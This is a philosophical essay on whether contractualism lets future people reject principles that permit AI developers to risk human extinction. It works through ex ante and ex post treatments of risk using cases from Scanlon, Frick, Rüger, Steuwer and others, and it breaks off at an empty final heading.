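# Can future people reasonably reject principles that let AI developers risk human extinction?

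## What reasonable rejection asks, and why it does not depend on reciprocity

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that a person acts wrongly when she could not justify her action to everyone it affects. The theory covers only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to one another, and Scanlon set aside duties regarding the natural environment.

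Suppose a company finishes an AI system that will probably do a great deal of good but may, some decades after its release, kill everyone then alive. This is an extinction-level risk, meaning a chance that everyone alive at some time dies and no one is born afterwards. Some of the people the system would kill have not been born when the company decides whether to release it. They cannot consent to the release or refuse it, and they will never be able to reward or punish the company for its choice. Could they still reasonably reject a principle that permits the release?

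The name "contractualism" is misleading here because a contract suggests parties with something to trade. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) writes that he somewhat regrets the name because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles.

### The test, step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* takes Scanlon's formula from his 1998 book. Under this formula, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles "for the general regulation of behaviour" that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement".

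In *What We Owe to Future People* (2015), an Oxford thesis that extends the theory to later generations, Finneron-Burns turns this into a procedure for testing a principle P that permits an action A in circumstances C. The procedure compares the burdens that people would bear if others were free to do A with the burdens that others would bear if A were forbidden. If the objections to forbidding A are minor compared with the objections to permitting it, it is reasonable to reject P, and doing A in C is wrong. A complaint is one person's objection to a principle, measured by what the principle does to that person.

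In the AI company's case, A is releasing the system. C includes what the company knows about the size of the risk, the benefits it expects and whether waiting would reduce the danger. P might be that a developer may release a system that carries an extinction-level risk whenever it expects large benefits. This principle affects the company's owners and staff, customers who would save time or money, patients the system might help cure, living people who expect no benefit from it, and people born after the release. Someone born after the release can complain that P exposes her to being killed. The owners can complain that they would lose income under a ban, and customers that they would lose a convenience.

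The comparison is difficult partly because a patient who will die without the system has a grave complaint against the ban. It is also difficult because P exposes later-born people only to a chance of death. The result therefore depends heavily on whether we judge complaints by people's prospects before the outcome is known (ex ante contractualism) or by the harms and benefits they would have once it is settled (ex post contractualism).

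Besides P and a flat ban, a third principle might permit release only after years of further testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden someone else more, my burden gives me no reason to reject it. We can write c(P) for the gravest complaint that anyone has against P. Roughly, someone can reasonably reject P if c(Q) is smaller than c(P) for some available alternative Q. The inequality is only rough because complaints do not all reduce to amounts of well-being on a common scale.

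### What counts as a complaint

Only effects on individuals count as grounds for rejection. Finneron-Burns gives the example of an old oak. Someone who wants to stop others felling it can object that her own life would be poorer without it, but not that the tree has value in itself, because destroying something of value does not in itself wrong her. This personal-reasons restriction also rules out an objection many people have to extinction, that a universe without human beings would be worse. Such values can count only indirectly. For example, a principle that forbade people to act on their concern for humanity's survival would interfere with how they live, and that interference is a personal reason to reject it.

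Personal reasons need not be about welfare, however. Finneron-Burns retells a case of James Woodward's in which an airline refuses to let a man board because of his skin colour, and the plane crashes, killing everyone. The refusal saved his life, but it treated him arbitrarily, so he can still reject a principle that permits it. Later-born people whom the risk happened to spare might have a similar complaint against a company that never considered them, though it is hard to see how to weigh that complaint against a patient's loss of a cure.

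Scanlon also refuses to add up complaints across people. He compares each person's complaint, made on her own behalf, with each competing complaint one at a time. He illustrated this individualist restriction with the Transmitter Room, a passage that the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) reproduces. Electrical equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, mangling his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury will get no worse if they wait.

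A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, must accept that a large enough audience would justify delaying Jones's rescue. If each viewer's disappointment is one ten-thousandth as bad as Jones's hour of pain, twenty thousand viewers together lose twice as much as he does. A contractualist compares individual complaints, so the number of viewers doesn't matter. Jones's complaint against waiting is stronger than any single viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football, so he should be rescued now even if a billion people are watching.

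The same reasoning prevents a developer from defending a dangerous release by adding up small conveniences to a billion customers and weighing the total against one person's death. But it also prevents adding up the victims' complaints. If the system kills eight billion people, the number doesn't make any one victim's complaint stronger, because the other deaths do not happen to her. This result is awkward for a theory that people want to apply to extinction, and critics have made the same objection with smaller numbers.

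In John Taurek's 1977 case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide drowns whoever remains. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five. But all six have the same complaint against being left, and tossing a coin gives each of them an even chance of rescue. No other method gives everyone as good a chance, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Contractualists can still conclude that the lifeguard should save the five by letting one of them object that a coin toss is the right method for one person against one. The lone swimmer's claim balances that of another of the five, so tossing a coin here would treat the objector as if she were not on the rock.

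That argument works as a tie-breaker, so it needs complaints of equal strength. Derek Parfit constructed cases where they are unequal. In one, Blue and a million other people will die at 30 without an intervention. The first possible intervention would give Blue alone 40 more years, and the second would give everyone, including Blue, 5 more years. Blue would lose 35 years if the second were chosen, while each of the others would lose only 5 if the first were chosen, so the individualist restriction favours Blue. Parfit called that conclusion clearly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon replied that contractualism becomes far more demanding without the restrictions to personal and individual reasons.

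Walter Sinnott-Armstrong raised a different objection, which Finneron-Burns discusses, that Scanlon begs the question against anyone who thinks we should add up different people's losses, because he rules this out from the start. Scanlon defends the restriction as part of the idea of justifying a principle to each person. That explains why a contractualist would adopt it, but it gives a utilitarian little reason to. The restriction is most convincing in cases like Jones's, with one grave loss against many trivial ones, and least convincing where very many people face losses that are smaller but still serious.

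Nobody choosing a principle can consider the tastes and plans of every person it will affect, so we compare the objections that people could raise from different standpoints, which are types of position under a principle. For promises, the standpoints are those of the person who promises, the person who relies on the promise and perhaps a third party. The relevant reasons are ones that people in such positions commonly have, such as wanting to avoid injury or to control what happens to their bodies. A standpoint counts even if very few people will occupy it. Being born after the risk was taken is also a standpoint. A developer cannot know the name or character of a person in that position, but can still know that she has reason not to want to be killed.

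### People who can give nothing back

Finneron-Burns sets out the five groups that Scanlon considered when asking to whom people owe justification. The widest includes anything for which life can go better or worse. The second includes only those that are also conscious and can feel pain. The third also requires the ability to judge things better or worse and to hold attitudes that respond to reasons, and the fourth requires the ability to make specifically moral judgements. The fifth and narrowest includes only those with whom it is also advantageous to enter into mutual restraint and cooperation. Scanlon chose the third, which he thought differed little in practice from the fourth, and he expressly refused to require that cooperation be advantageous.

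Finneron-Burns gives the example of a homeless man with severe disabilities who can neither benefit a passer-by materially nor harm her. If morality covered only people who could help or harm her, she would have no reason to justify anything to him. On Scanlon's account, her reason comes from the value of mutual recognition, which means treating others as people who can assess reasons and to whom she can answer for her conduct. That value does not depend on whether he can offer her anything in return.

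This does not depend on when a person lives. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Scanlon wrote that any actual human being "constitutes a point of view relative to which the question of justifiability makes sense", including "those who are already dead, or are not yet born". He specified actual people because he thought it too broad to require justification to all merely possible people and too narrow to require it only to the living. On this view, justification is owed to a woman who is born in 2040 and killed in 2060 by a system released in 2026, but not to someone who is never born because the system killed her would-be parents.

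Theories in the line of Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier, by contrast, derive moral rules from cooperation that benefits every self-interested party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such theories leave people with no obligations to future generations with whom they cannot interact. A contractualist who plans a power plant that will leak radiation long after her death can still ask whether the people it will injure could reasonably object.

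No one literally has to speak for the unborn, either. Finneron-Burns considers appointing present people as trustees for later ones but rejects the idea, because the test concerns what a person in a given standpoint could reasonably reject. Even among contemporaries, it never required anyone to collect actual objections. She responds similarly to the worry that people feel no affection for remote descendants and cannot, in Scanlon's phrase, "live in harmony" with them. People can act on principles they could defend to a stranger face to face, even if they never meet and the stranger never learns how they acted.

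### Burdens that run one way

Present people might accept all of this and still object. If a principle obliges the company to hold its system back, the burdens fall on people alive now, as patients wait longer for treatments and investors lose money. People born later receive the protection and will never give up anything in return. Scanlon accepts that a principle can be rejected because it distributes burdens unfairly. An arrangement in which the same side always bears the burdens looks unfair in this way, and people can object to it without being selfish.

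The reply starts from the word "general" in Scanlon's formula. A principle for the general regulation of behaviour applies to every generation. It binds the people of 2026 towards those born in 2060, and the people of 2060 towards those born in 2100, just as it bound the people of 1950 towards nearly everyone now alive. A woman whom the principle restrains is therefore also someone it was supposed to protect from earlier generations, and she cannot claim that protection while rejecting the restraint that gives it to others.

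This defeats the charge that the principle singles out the living, but it does not make the burdens equal. Nobody in 1950 could have built a dangerous AI system, so if the rule covers only such systems, the present generation may be the first that has to give anything up. A broader rule about extinction-level risks from any source spreads the burden across more generations, but not necessarily evenly. Earlier people may also have broken the rule, in which case their successors must follow it without having benefited from it.

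Contractualists can make this reply without relying on a chain of repayments, in which each generation passes on what it received. If the reply did rely on one, those gaps would defeat it, and it would still depend on reciprocity. Finneron-Burns imagines Carol, who is alive now, and Fred, who will live later. One principle requires Carol to buy a hybrid car, which leaves her a little less to spend. The only alternative lets everyone drive what they like and leaves Fred with pollution that damages his health, income and food supply. Other things being equal, Carol cannot reasonably reject the first principle, because Fred's complaint against the second is much more serious, whether or not he will ever do anything for her.

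Someone alive today who refuses to bear any burden without getting something in return is closer to Gerald Gaus's view, which Scanlon criticises in his 2025 paper. Gaus requires that every citizen have sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer a principle to having none in that area of life. A single citizen who does not care about certain people can therefore block any duty to help them. Scanlon objects that this shows no respect for the people whose need she dismisses. On his view, whether her reasons for rejecting a principle are sufficient depends partly on others' reasons for wanting its protection.

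The protest has some force when the burden is large. Finneron-Burns allows present people to reject a principle that requires too great a sacrifice of them relative to what later people would gain, and she accepts that a generation unable to live decently without using up a resource has a serious case for using it. It is far from clear how much sacrifice is too much. Elizabeth Ashford has argued that comparing complaints leads to an exceedingly demanding duty to aid people in need, and Scanlon concedes that his test tends towards requirements of that kind. He also allows that some questions about whether a reason is sufficient may have no determinate answer. If an AI developer waits, it could lose a few months' revenue, or patients whom the system would have saved could die. The fact that every generation is bound alike gives present people no ground for refusing to give up the revenue, but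 it does not settle whether they must accept the deaths.

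## Two vaccines for a million children: judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists have to decide how much a chance of death counts before they can weigh a later-born person's complaint against a patient's. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, devised two cases that isolate this problem. In both, a virus will kill a million young children unless we vaccinate them, and we can make only one vaccine.

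In the case with unknown victims, we could make a paralysing vaccine or a risky one. The paralysing vaccine saves every child's life, but the virus still permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The risky vaccine gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping all harm and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no protection and dying. Each child's outcome is independent of the others'.

In the case with known victims, the alternative to the paralysing vaccine is a selective one. It is certain to protect 999,000 children completely and to fail for the other 1,000 because of a feature of their genotype. We know who these 1,000 are. About as many children die under the risky vaccine as under the selective one, but Frick thinks we may use the risky vaccine but not the selective one.

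### Two ways to measure a complaint

Ex ante contractualism measures a person's complaint against a principle by how the principle changes her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) multiplies each burden (b) the principle might impose on her by its probability (p) and adds the results, so her complaint is p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … She can reasonably reject the principle if her total is high and some alternative gives nobody a total as high. The sum covers only burdens that a single person might bear, so it respects the individualist restriction.

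Ex post contractualism measures people's complaints by the harms and benefits they would end up with once the outcome is settled. We can apply it before the outcome is known. We work out how a principle would distribute harms and benefits, then compare the objections of the people in each position, even if we cannot yet say who they are.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, compares the vaccines on a scale where life in full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. Ann, one of the children, can expect 8 from the paralysing vaccine and 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0, or 9.99, from the risky one. Every other child has the same prospects, so each would lose 1.99 in expectation if we chose the paralysing vaccine, and nobody has an overall complaint against the risky one. An ex ante contractualist therefore chooses the risky vaccine, and would do so whenever life with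 a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99.

An ex post contractualist chooses the paralysing vaccine, although every child has better prospects with the risky one. The chance that all million children survive the risky vaccine is 0.999 raised to the millionth power, which is practically zero, so we know that some child will die. That child would have lived at level 8 with the paralysing vaccine, so her complaint against the risky one is 8. If we choose the paralysing vaccine, the strongest complaint is only 2, from a child whom the risky one would have left unharmed.

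Ex ante and ex post contractualists agree on the paralysing vaccine over the selective one when the victims are known, because a doomed child will certainly lose 8 under the selective vaccine, whether we look at her prospects or at how she ends up. They disagree about the risky vaccine and the selective one. An ex ante contractualist prefers the risky vaccine, because it raises a doomed child's expectation from 0 to 9.99 and lowers each other child's by only 0.01. Rüger expects an ex post contractualist to be indifferent, because some child dies either way. Frick regards this indifference as a mistake, because choosing the selective vaccine means leaving particular, known children to die.

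### The case for judging by prospects

Frick's main argument starts with a case in which Ann is the only child with the virus. Anyone concerned for her would give her the risky vaccine. Now a second child arrives with the same prospects, and treating him does not make Ann worse off. His arrival gives us no reason to treat either of them differently, and the same holds as we add more children, up to a million. If the vaccine does not work for Ann, we can still tell her that we chose what was best for her given what we knew. We could not honestly say that to any child after choosing the paralysing vaccine.

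The argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires us to choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does. Rüger rejects the principle but admits to finding the argument for it very seductive.

Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how acts combine. Acting in one individual's expected interests is fine, and many such acts may together make up a single act toward a group. A doctor who gave the risky vaccine to a million children, one per visit, would act well at each visit. Anyone who condemns the same injections when an official orders them all at once has to explain what makes them wrong in that case.

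Frick also sees an asymmetry in the ex post view, which Suikkanen explains with a child named Clara. Clara is the only child involved, and she takes the risky vaccine and dies. The gamble was a good one, so she has no grounds for complaint. A child who dies in the mass vaccination faced the same odds, yet ex post contractualists give her a strong complaint because somebody else would have died if she had not died. Frick objects that this makes one child's complaint depend on the fates of others. He thinks the individualist restriction should rule this out, because it combines complaints across different possible outcomes.

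Judging by prospects also lets the number of people affected matter without adding up different people's complaints. Suppose rescuers can save either one person from death or a hundred people from paralysis. If we compare individual complaints after the fact, the one person has the strongest. But before anyone is in danger, each of us is far more likely to end up among the hundred. Suikkanen notes that a general principle of saving the many can therefore give everyone better prospects.

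The same reasoning would count against rescuing Jones, the man trapped in the transmitter room. Suppose that each of us is equally likely to be Jones or any one of the viewers, and that each viewer's disappointment is again one ten-thousandth as bad as his pain. If there are more than ten thousand viewers, everyone has better prospects under a principle of leaving him there until the match ends. An ex ante contractualist who wants to rescue Jones has to assess prospects when the rescuers act, since by then they know he is the one in pain.

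### The case for judging by outcomes

In a case that Sophia Reibetanz Moreau proposed in 1998 and Suikkanen retells, judging by prospects looks plainly wrong. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can operate the device that would remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia if you went out to do it in this weather. The injury from the mine is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of being injured, so each has an ex ante complaint one tenth as strong as yours, and judging by prospects therefore lets you stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau replied that you know one of them will be badly injured, and that his identity is morally irrelevant.

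In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. They consider choices between an option that gives everyone somewhat better prospects and one that leaves those who end up worst off considerably better off. Their real-world example is a decision about mammograms that the US Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, explains the appeal to full information by imagining a guardian. If she knew that the risky vaccine would kill the child in her care, it wouldn't matter to her that he would have accepted the odds in ignorance. A guardian of all million children doesn't know which of them will die, but she knows that full information would reveal at least one child for whom the risky vaccine is fatal, and that she would then weigh that child's loss of 8 against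 other children's losses of 2. Since she can predict this now, not knowing who that child is gives her no reason to decide differently.

This also answers the argument that starts from Ann alone. The million individual choices look alike only because we are ignorant. With full information, we would see that the paralysing vaccine is better for some of the children. This answer assumes that there is already a fact about which children the other vaccine will fail, and Steuwer later limits its force for this reason.

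Scanlon judged principles ex post in 1998. He was worried about rules that are in everyone's interest beforehand but terrible for some people afterwards. One such rule would select a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments without their consent. The medical progress might improve everyone's prospects, even counting the small risk of selection, and then nobody could reject the rule ex ante. Frick answers with a decomposition test, which divides a complex policy into its voluntary actions and requires each action to be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. The policy fails the test because, after the draw, the experimenters would face known people with overwhelming complaints.

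Scanlon later changed his mind. His *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) discussed an example that Alex Voorhoeve had used against his account of responsibility, and Scanlon argued that the problem lay in how contractualism handles risk. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon has endorsed the ex ante view since then. Rüger adds that Scanlon credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

### Lost test results and glass boxes

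On Frick's version, a person's prospects depend on what we know about her, and Rüger argues that this gives weight to knowledge that shouldn't matter. Suppose we test all million children for the genotype that makes the selective vaccine useless. Exactly 1,000 have it, but a computer failure destroys the record of which children they are before anyone has seen it. As far as we know, each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the genotype, so her expectation from the selective vaccine is 9.99, the same as from the risky one. Frick must now permit the selective vaccine, which he forbids when we know who has the genotype. He accepts something close to this. If identifying these children would be very expensive, he thinks we may go ahead and tell each child that, given what we could reasonably spend on finding out more, the vaccine was highly likely to benefit her.

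The verdict can also change partway through a plan. Imagine two selective vaccines, each useless for a different unknown group of 1,000 children. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick one at random. Before the first injection, technicians recover the records showing which children the chosen vaccine won't protect. Those children now have full complaints against it, whereas each child's complaint against the other vaccine is discounted to reflect a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. By Frick's reasoning we should switch, and leave a different 1,000 children to die because their records are still missing. Rüger thinks we clearly should not. Frick could reply that we can offer the children in the unknown group a justification that we cannot offer those on the list, but the unknown group is also made up of real children, who are just as certain to die if we switch.

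In Rüger's other main case, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 are made of extra-heavy glass. We must tell the villain to shoot either at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25, which will disfigure each of those hostages and leave them at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If we refuse to choose, he kills everyone. Zeta would lose 10 points and each of the others 0.5, so every contractualist would save Zeta.

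If the boxes are instead opaque, nobody knows who is in the ordinary one, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each can expect 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. An ex ante contractualist therefore lets the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter, and he thinks the verdict brings back the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid.

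The algebra supports him. With m hostages behind heavy glass, each hostage's expected loss is 10/(m + 1) if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 0.5m/(m + 1) if he shoots at the others. Killing the one hostage in the ordinary box therefore gives everyone better prospects once m is greater than 20. Multiplying both losses by m + 1 gives 10 and 0.5m, the totals a utilitarian would compare. Frick can truthfully say that no complaint combines two people's losses, but his verdict will match a utilitarian's whenever everyone has an equal chance of occupying every position.

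Once a victim is known, the ex ante view can go to the opposite extreme. In another of Frick's cases, the miner Gareth is trapped underground. The money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent, saving an expected two lives. No other miner has a complaint as strong as Gareth's, so Frick would rescue him. With a million other miners, the same spending would save an expected 20,000 lives, but each miner's complaint would be no stronger than before. Frick accepts that rescuing Gareth would then be wrong, and he supplements contractualism with a concern for people's overall well-being. Rüger objects that a theory is hard to test if it borrows from utilitarianism whenever it fails, and that ex post contractualists could do the same. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, found that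 ex ante contractualism fits many intuitions about whether to save the greater number or those most at risk, though perhaps not all of them.

### Three forms of the ex post complaint

Someone will almost certainly die in the mass vaccination. Ex post contractualists disagree about what to do when it is possible that nobody will die.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, understands ex post contractualism as counting a harm in full, however unlikely it is. Applied strictly, this undiscounted form would forbid giving the risky vaccine even to Ann alone, because in one possible outcome she dies and has a complaint of 8. The same reasoning could also forbid flying and driving. Reibetanz Moreau avoided some of these results by counting the eventual victim's complaint only when it is certain that there will be a victim. Steuwer objects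 that so much should not depend on certainty. Suppose a coin toss will harm one of two people and benefit the other. If we add the remote possibility that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody, harm is no longer certain, but nothing morally important has changed.

A discounted complaint is an ex post complaint reduced in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. Steuwer explains how discounting could work when we don't know who or how many will suffer. We rank everyone from worst off to best off in each possible outcome, and treat "the worst-off person" as a single position that different people may fill. We then reduce the complaint attached to that position by the probability that whoever fills it escapes harm. Rüger prefers this kind of approach. In the case of Gareth and the 100 miners, he calculates that leaving the mine as it is carries only about a 60 per cent chance of at least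 two deaths, so an ex post contractualist need not treat the choice as one certain death against two.

Discounting makes the verdict depend on how many people one decision covers. In Steuwer's example, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. The chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent for the state's forty million people, but only slightly over 1 per cent for the 450,000 people of Santa Barbara County. Every county government of that size might therefore be free to release the chemical, while the state government might not, even though each resident faces the same gamble either way. This is Hare's problem about sets of acts again, and it is hard to say whom the state would wrong if no county wrongs anyone.

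Suikkanen proposes a third form, risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism, which counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith as the target and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object that Jones imposed a serious risk on him. If the gun does fire, Smith has an objection to his death as well as to the risk. Both objections belong to one person, so the individualist restriction allows us to add them.

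In the vaccine case, a child given the paralysing vaccine can complain of a paralysed leg and of having faced a 100 per cent risk of it. A child who dies from the virus after getting the risky vaccine can complain of death and of having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If risks are given enough weight, the first child's combined complaint is stronger and we should choose the risky vaccine. On Rüger's scale, a paralysed leg is a loss of 2 and death is a loss of 8. If w is the weight of a risk relative to its expected loss, the risky vaccine wins when 2 + 2w is greater than 8 + 0.008w, so w must be at least a little over 3.

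This weight is large, and it comes close to double counting, since the certainty of losing the use of a leg adds little to the loss itself. Suikkanen also says that some version of his view will match the right verdicts in such cases, whatever they are. That protects his view from counterexamples but leaves the weights without independent support.

### From one doomed victim to a risk that everyone shares

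Michael Otsuka constructed a sequence of cases in which each person's risk stays the same while its distribution changes. Steuwer retells it and adds a final case. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and we can avert the disaster in two ways. In one, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will certainly lose a leg. The other gives each of forty million Californians a 1 in 40 million risk of death, so in every case we expect one death. The last four columns of the table show which state's residents should bear the burden according to each version of contractualism.

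| Case | How the risk falls on California | Frick | Steuwer | Ex post, undiscounted | Ex post, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud will kill the one person with a certain genetic predisposition, whom nobody can identify | California | Florida | Florida | Florida |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel, governed by pure chance, will kill exactly one person | California | California | Florida | Florida |
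| Guns | Forty million separate guns each have a 1 in 40 million chance of killing the person they point at | California | California | Florida | Florida |
| Gas | A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone, and otherwise harms nobody | California | California | Florida | California |

Suikkanen's version has no column because its verdicts depend on the weight he gives to risk. Otsuka himself judges that Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel.

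Frick's version and the undiscounted ex post version are consistent throughout, but each has an implication that is hard to accept. Frick's reasoning implies that we should release the dust over California to save Bob's leg, although the dust is certain to kill someone who is already alive and already has the predisposition. An undiscounted ex post contractualist would sacrifice Bob's leg even if the chance of the gas turning toxic were one in a trillion.

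With discounting, the verdict on Gas differs from the verdict on Wheel and Guns. The worst-off Californian is certain to die in Wheel and has a 63 per cent chance of dying in Guns. In Gas, everyone lives or dies together, so even the worst-off person has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Steuwer thinks this is a serious problem for ex post contractualists because he believes they should accept a principle he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. It requires us to treat two cases alike if they differ only in how the same expected loss is distributed across the possible outcomes. A death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die with her, so the possibility that nobody dies should balance the possibility that many do. Victor Tadros disagrees. He argues that we have a special reason to prevent harm that is certain to happen, since two people's deaths do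 not add up to a double loss for anyone.

To treat Gas like Wheel, an ex post contractualist would have to add up forty million tiny complaints and weigh the total against Bob's leg, which looks like adding up the football viewers' complaints against Jones. Partial aggregation might allow the first sum but not the second. It lets us add up smaller complaints only if each is close enough in strength to the larger one it opposes, and perhaps even a tiny risk of death is close enough to the loss of a leg, while missing a match is not. Steuwer replies that an ex ante contractualist could then add up the tiny complaints in Wheel too, which leaves much less reason to judge ex post.

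Zameska argues that contractualists should reject the equal treatment principle altogether. Suppose you must either fire a revolver once at someone, with one round in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but contractualists owe justification to actual people. If you fire the gun and the box turns out to be empty, you have endangered someone for nobody's benefit. Zameska would therefore destroy the box, and admits that the argument seems to require this even when the box may contain a hundred people. The argument weakens Steuwer's principle in cases where someone may not exist, but it doesn't distinguish Wheel from Gas, because every Californian exists in both.

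Steuwer's own proposal is objective ex ante contractualism, which judges by the chance that each person really faces, whatever we know about her. Before we act, the Californian with the genetic predisposition can object that the dust is certain to kill her, because that description picks out the same person however things turn out. But "the Californian whom the ball will hit" picks out different people in different possible outcomes, and nobody fits it before the wheel spins. Ex ante contractualists need some rule about descriptions in any case. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Mahtani (2017) argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we designate her, and that the Pareto principle gives inconsistent results without limits on designation.

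Steuwer defends the difference between Dust and Wheel by appealing to the idea that we must justify an act to each person. If we take Bob's leg to protect the wheel's potential victim, Bob can ask whose complaint was stronger than his, and nobody will ever be able to tell him, because the wheel never spins. Steuwer also uses a story, which Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for, about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Pilots there had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights with heavier bomb loads would have spared the other half and doubled the number of survivors, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks we would object just as strongly if nobody knew which pilots lacked the fuel to return, because the plan would still send them to certain death, whereas the ordinary missions left every pilot a chance.

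His view also avoids Rüger's objections. A selective vaccine dooms the children with the wrong genotype whether or not we have a list of them, and the person behind ordinary glass faces certain death whether or not we can see her. If a vaccine instead fails because of a random mutation, its victims are unlucky rather than doomed, and we may use it.

Rüger anticipated this argument and doubted that objective chances exist. If the laws of physics already fix every outcome, every victim is doomed. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level of description. Even if the exact force of a flip determines how a coin lands, no one can choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. We can only choose to flip it, and at the level of coins and people the past leaves the result open. It is debatable whether this weakens the victim's complaint, because Frick, who also judges by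 prospects, denies that the difference between objective chance and ignorance matters morally.

Steuwer's view keeps a bias against unknown victims as well. Suppose the wheel will drop ten balls and kill ten people. Each Californian's risk is only 1 in 4 million, so by his reasoning we may save Bob's leg and let ten people die. Many people would save the ten. They would also accept ten expected deaths from a vaccine that spares all of California a two-month limp, and save one man's leg rather than prevent any number of limps. These preferences form a cycle. Steuwer breaks it by denying that we must choose the ten over Bob, since none of them had a complaint as strong as his when we decided. He allows that at some number of deaths we should depart from contractualism, much as people who believe in rights allow them to be overridden to avert a catastrophe. Frick made a similar concession about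 the million miners, so both versions of ex ante contractualism rely on reasons from outside the theory when enough lives are at stake.

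## Flying and driving: risks that people impose on one another

Every child in the mass vaccination could expect to gain from the risky vaccine. Air travel is harder to justify because parts that come loose in flight can fall on someone who never flies. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) describes a simplified case in which ten million people live under flight paths and get nothing from aviation. Each has a 1 in a million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling debris. We should expect about ten injuries, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody is injured is about 1 in 22,000. One victim is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses his left arm while tilling his field.

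If debris from planes sometimes kills people on the ground, flying will almost certainly kill a bystander eventually. Her loss is much greater than any one passenger's loss if we ban flying and he has to take the train. It therefore seems that she could reasonably reject any principle that permits flying. Hardly anyone believes this, and Scanlon himself thought that a ban would be "too confining". Similar reasoning would also rule out driving and building bridges.

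### Forbidding too much, or adding up after all

Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that the theory would remain very demanding in any world we could realistically bring about, whereas a plausible utilitarianism would demand much less in a better world. Safer aircraft, for example, would reduce the number of victims, but a contractualist who judges by outcomes would still have to answer the gravest remaining complaint. According to Endörfer, Ashford objects that it would be extremely burdensome to avoid everything that carries even a remote risk to people who gain nothing from it.

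Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, presents this as a dilemma. If people know how they will fare under a principle, almost every principle will face a veto, because almost every activity eventually kills somebody. John Broome called this moral gridlock. If people instead judge a principle by their prospects under it, and everyone has the same prospects, they will all prefer the principle with the largest total benefit, as in Rüger's case of the opaque glass boxes. Fried concludes that contractualists who judge by prospects add up benefits and harms, just as utilitarians do.

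Many contractualists compromise by counting harms in full when they are certain and discounting mere risks. Fried thinks this distinction underlies Scanlon's treatment of Jones, the man trapped in the transmitter room. Scanlon would interrupt the broadcast of the match to free Jones, but he would also let a company build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He requires adequate precautions and the workers' consent, and says that the company merely fails to prevent accidents. In Fried's view, the real difference is that we know about Jones when we decide.

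She doubts that so much can depend on whether harm is certain. No single act is certain to cause harm, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. Yet nearly any act will kill someone if enough people perform it often enough. If contractualism covers only cases of certain harm, it covers just a few unusual rescues and leaves almost all regulation of dangerous activity to utilitarians.

Fried allows an exception for people whose prospects are worse than everyone else's. Suppose the cheapest place for a toxic waste dump is beside a poor town, because land prices will fall least there. The residents would bear most of the risk and get at most an ordinary share of the benefit, and Fried thinks fairness may support giving them a veto. She expects such cases to be rare, and warns that a veto for every burdened group would soon bring back gridlock. But such cases may be very common between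 generations, because one generation can take the benefit of an activity and leave the danger to the next. The people who decide can often see this in advance.

### Ways of permitting flight

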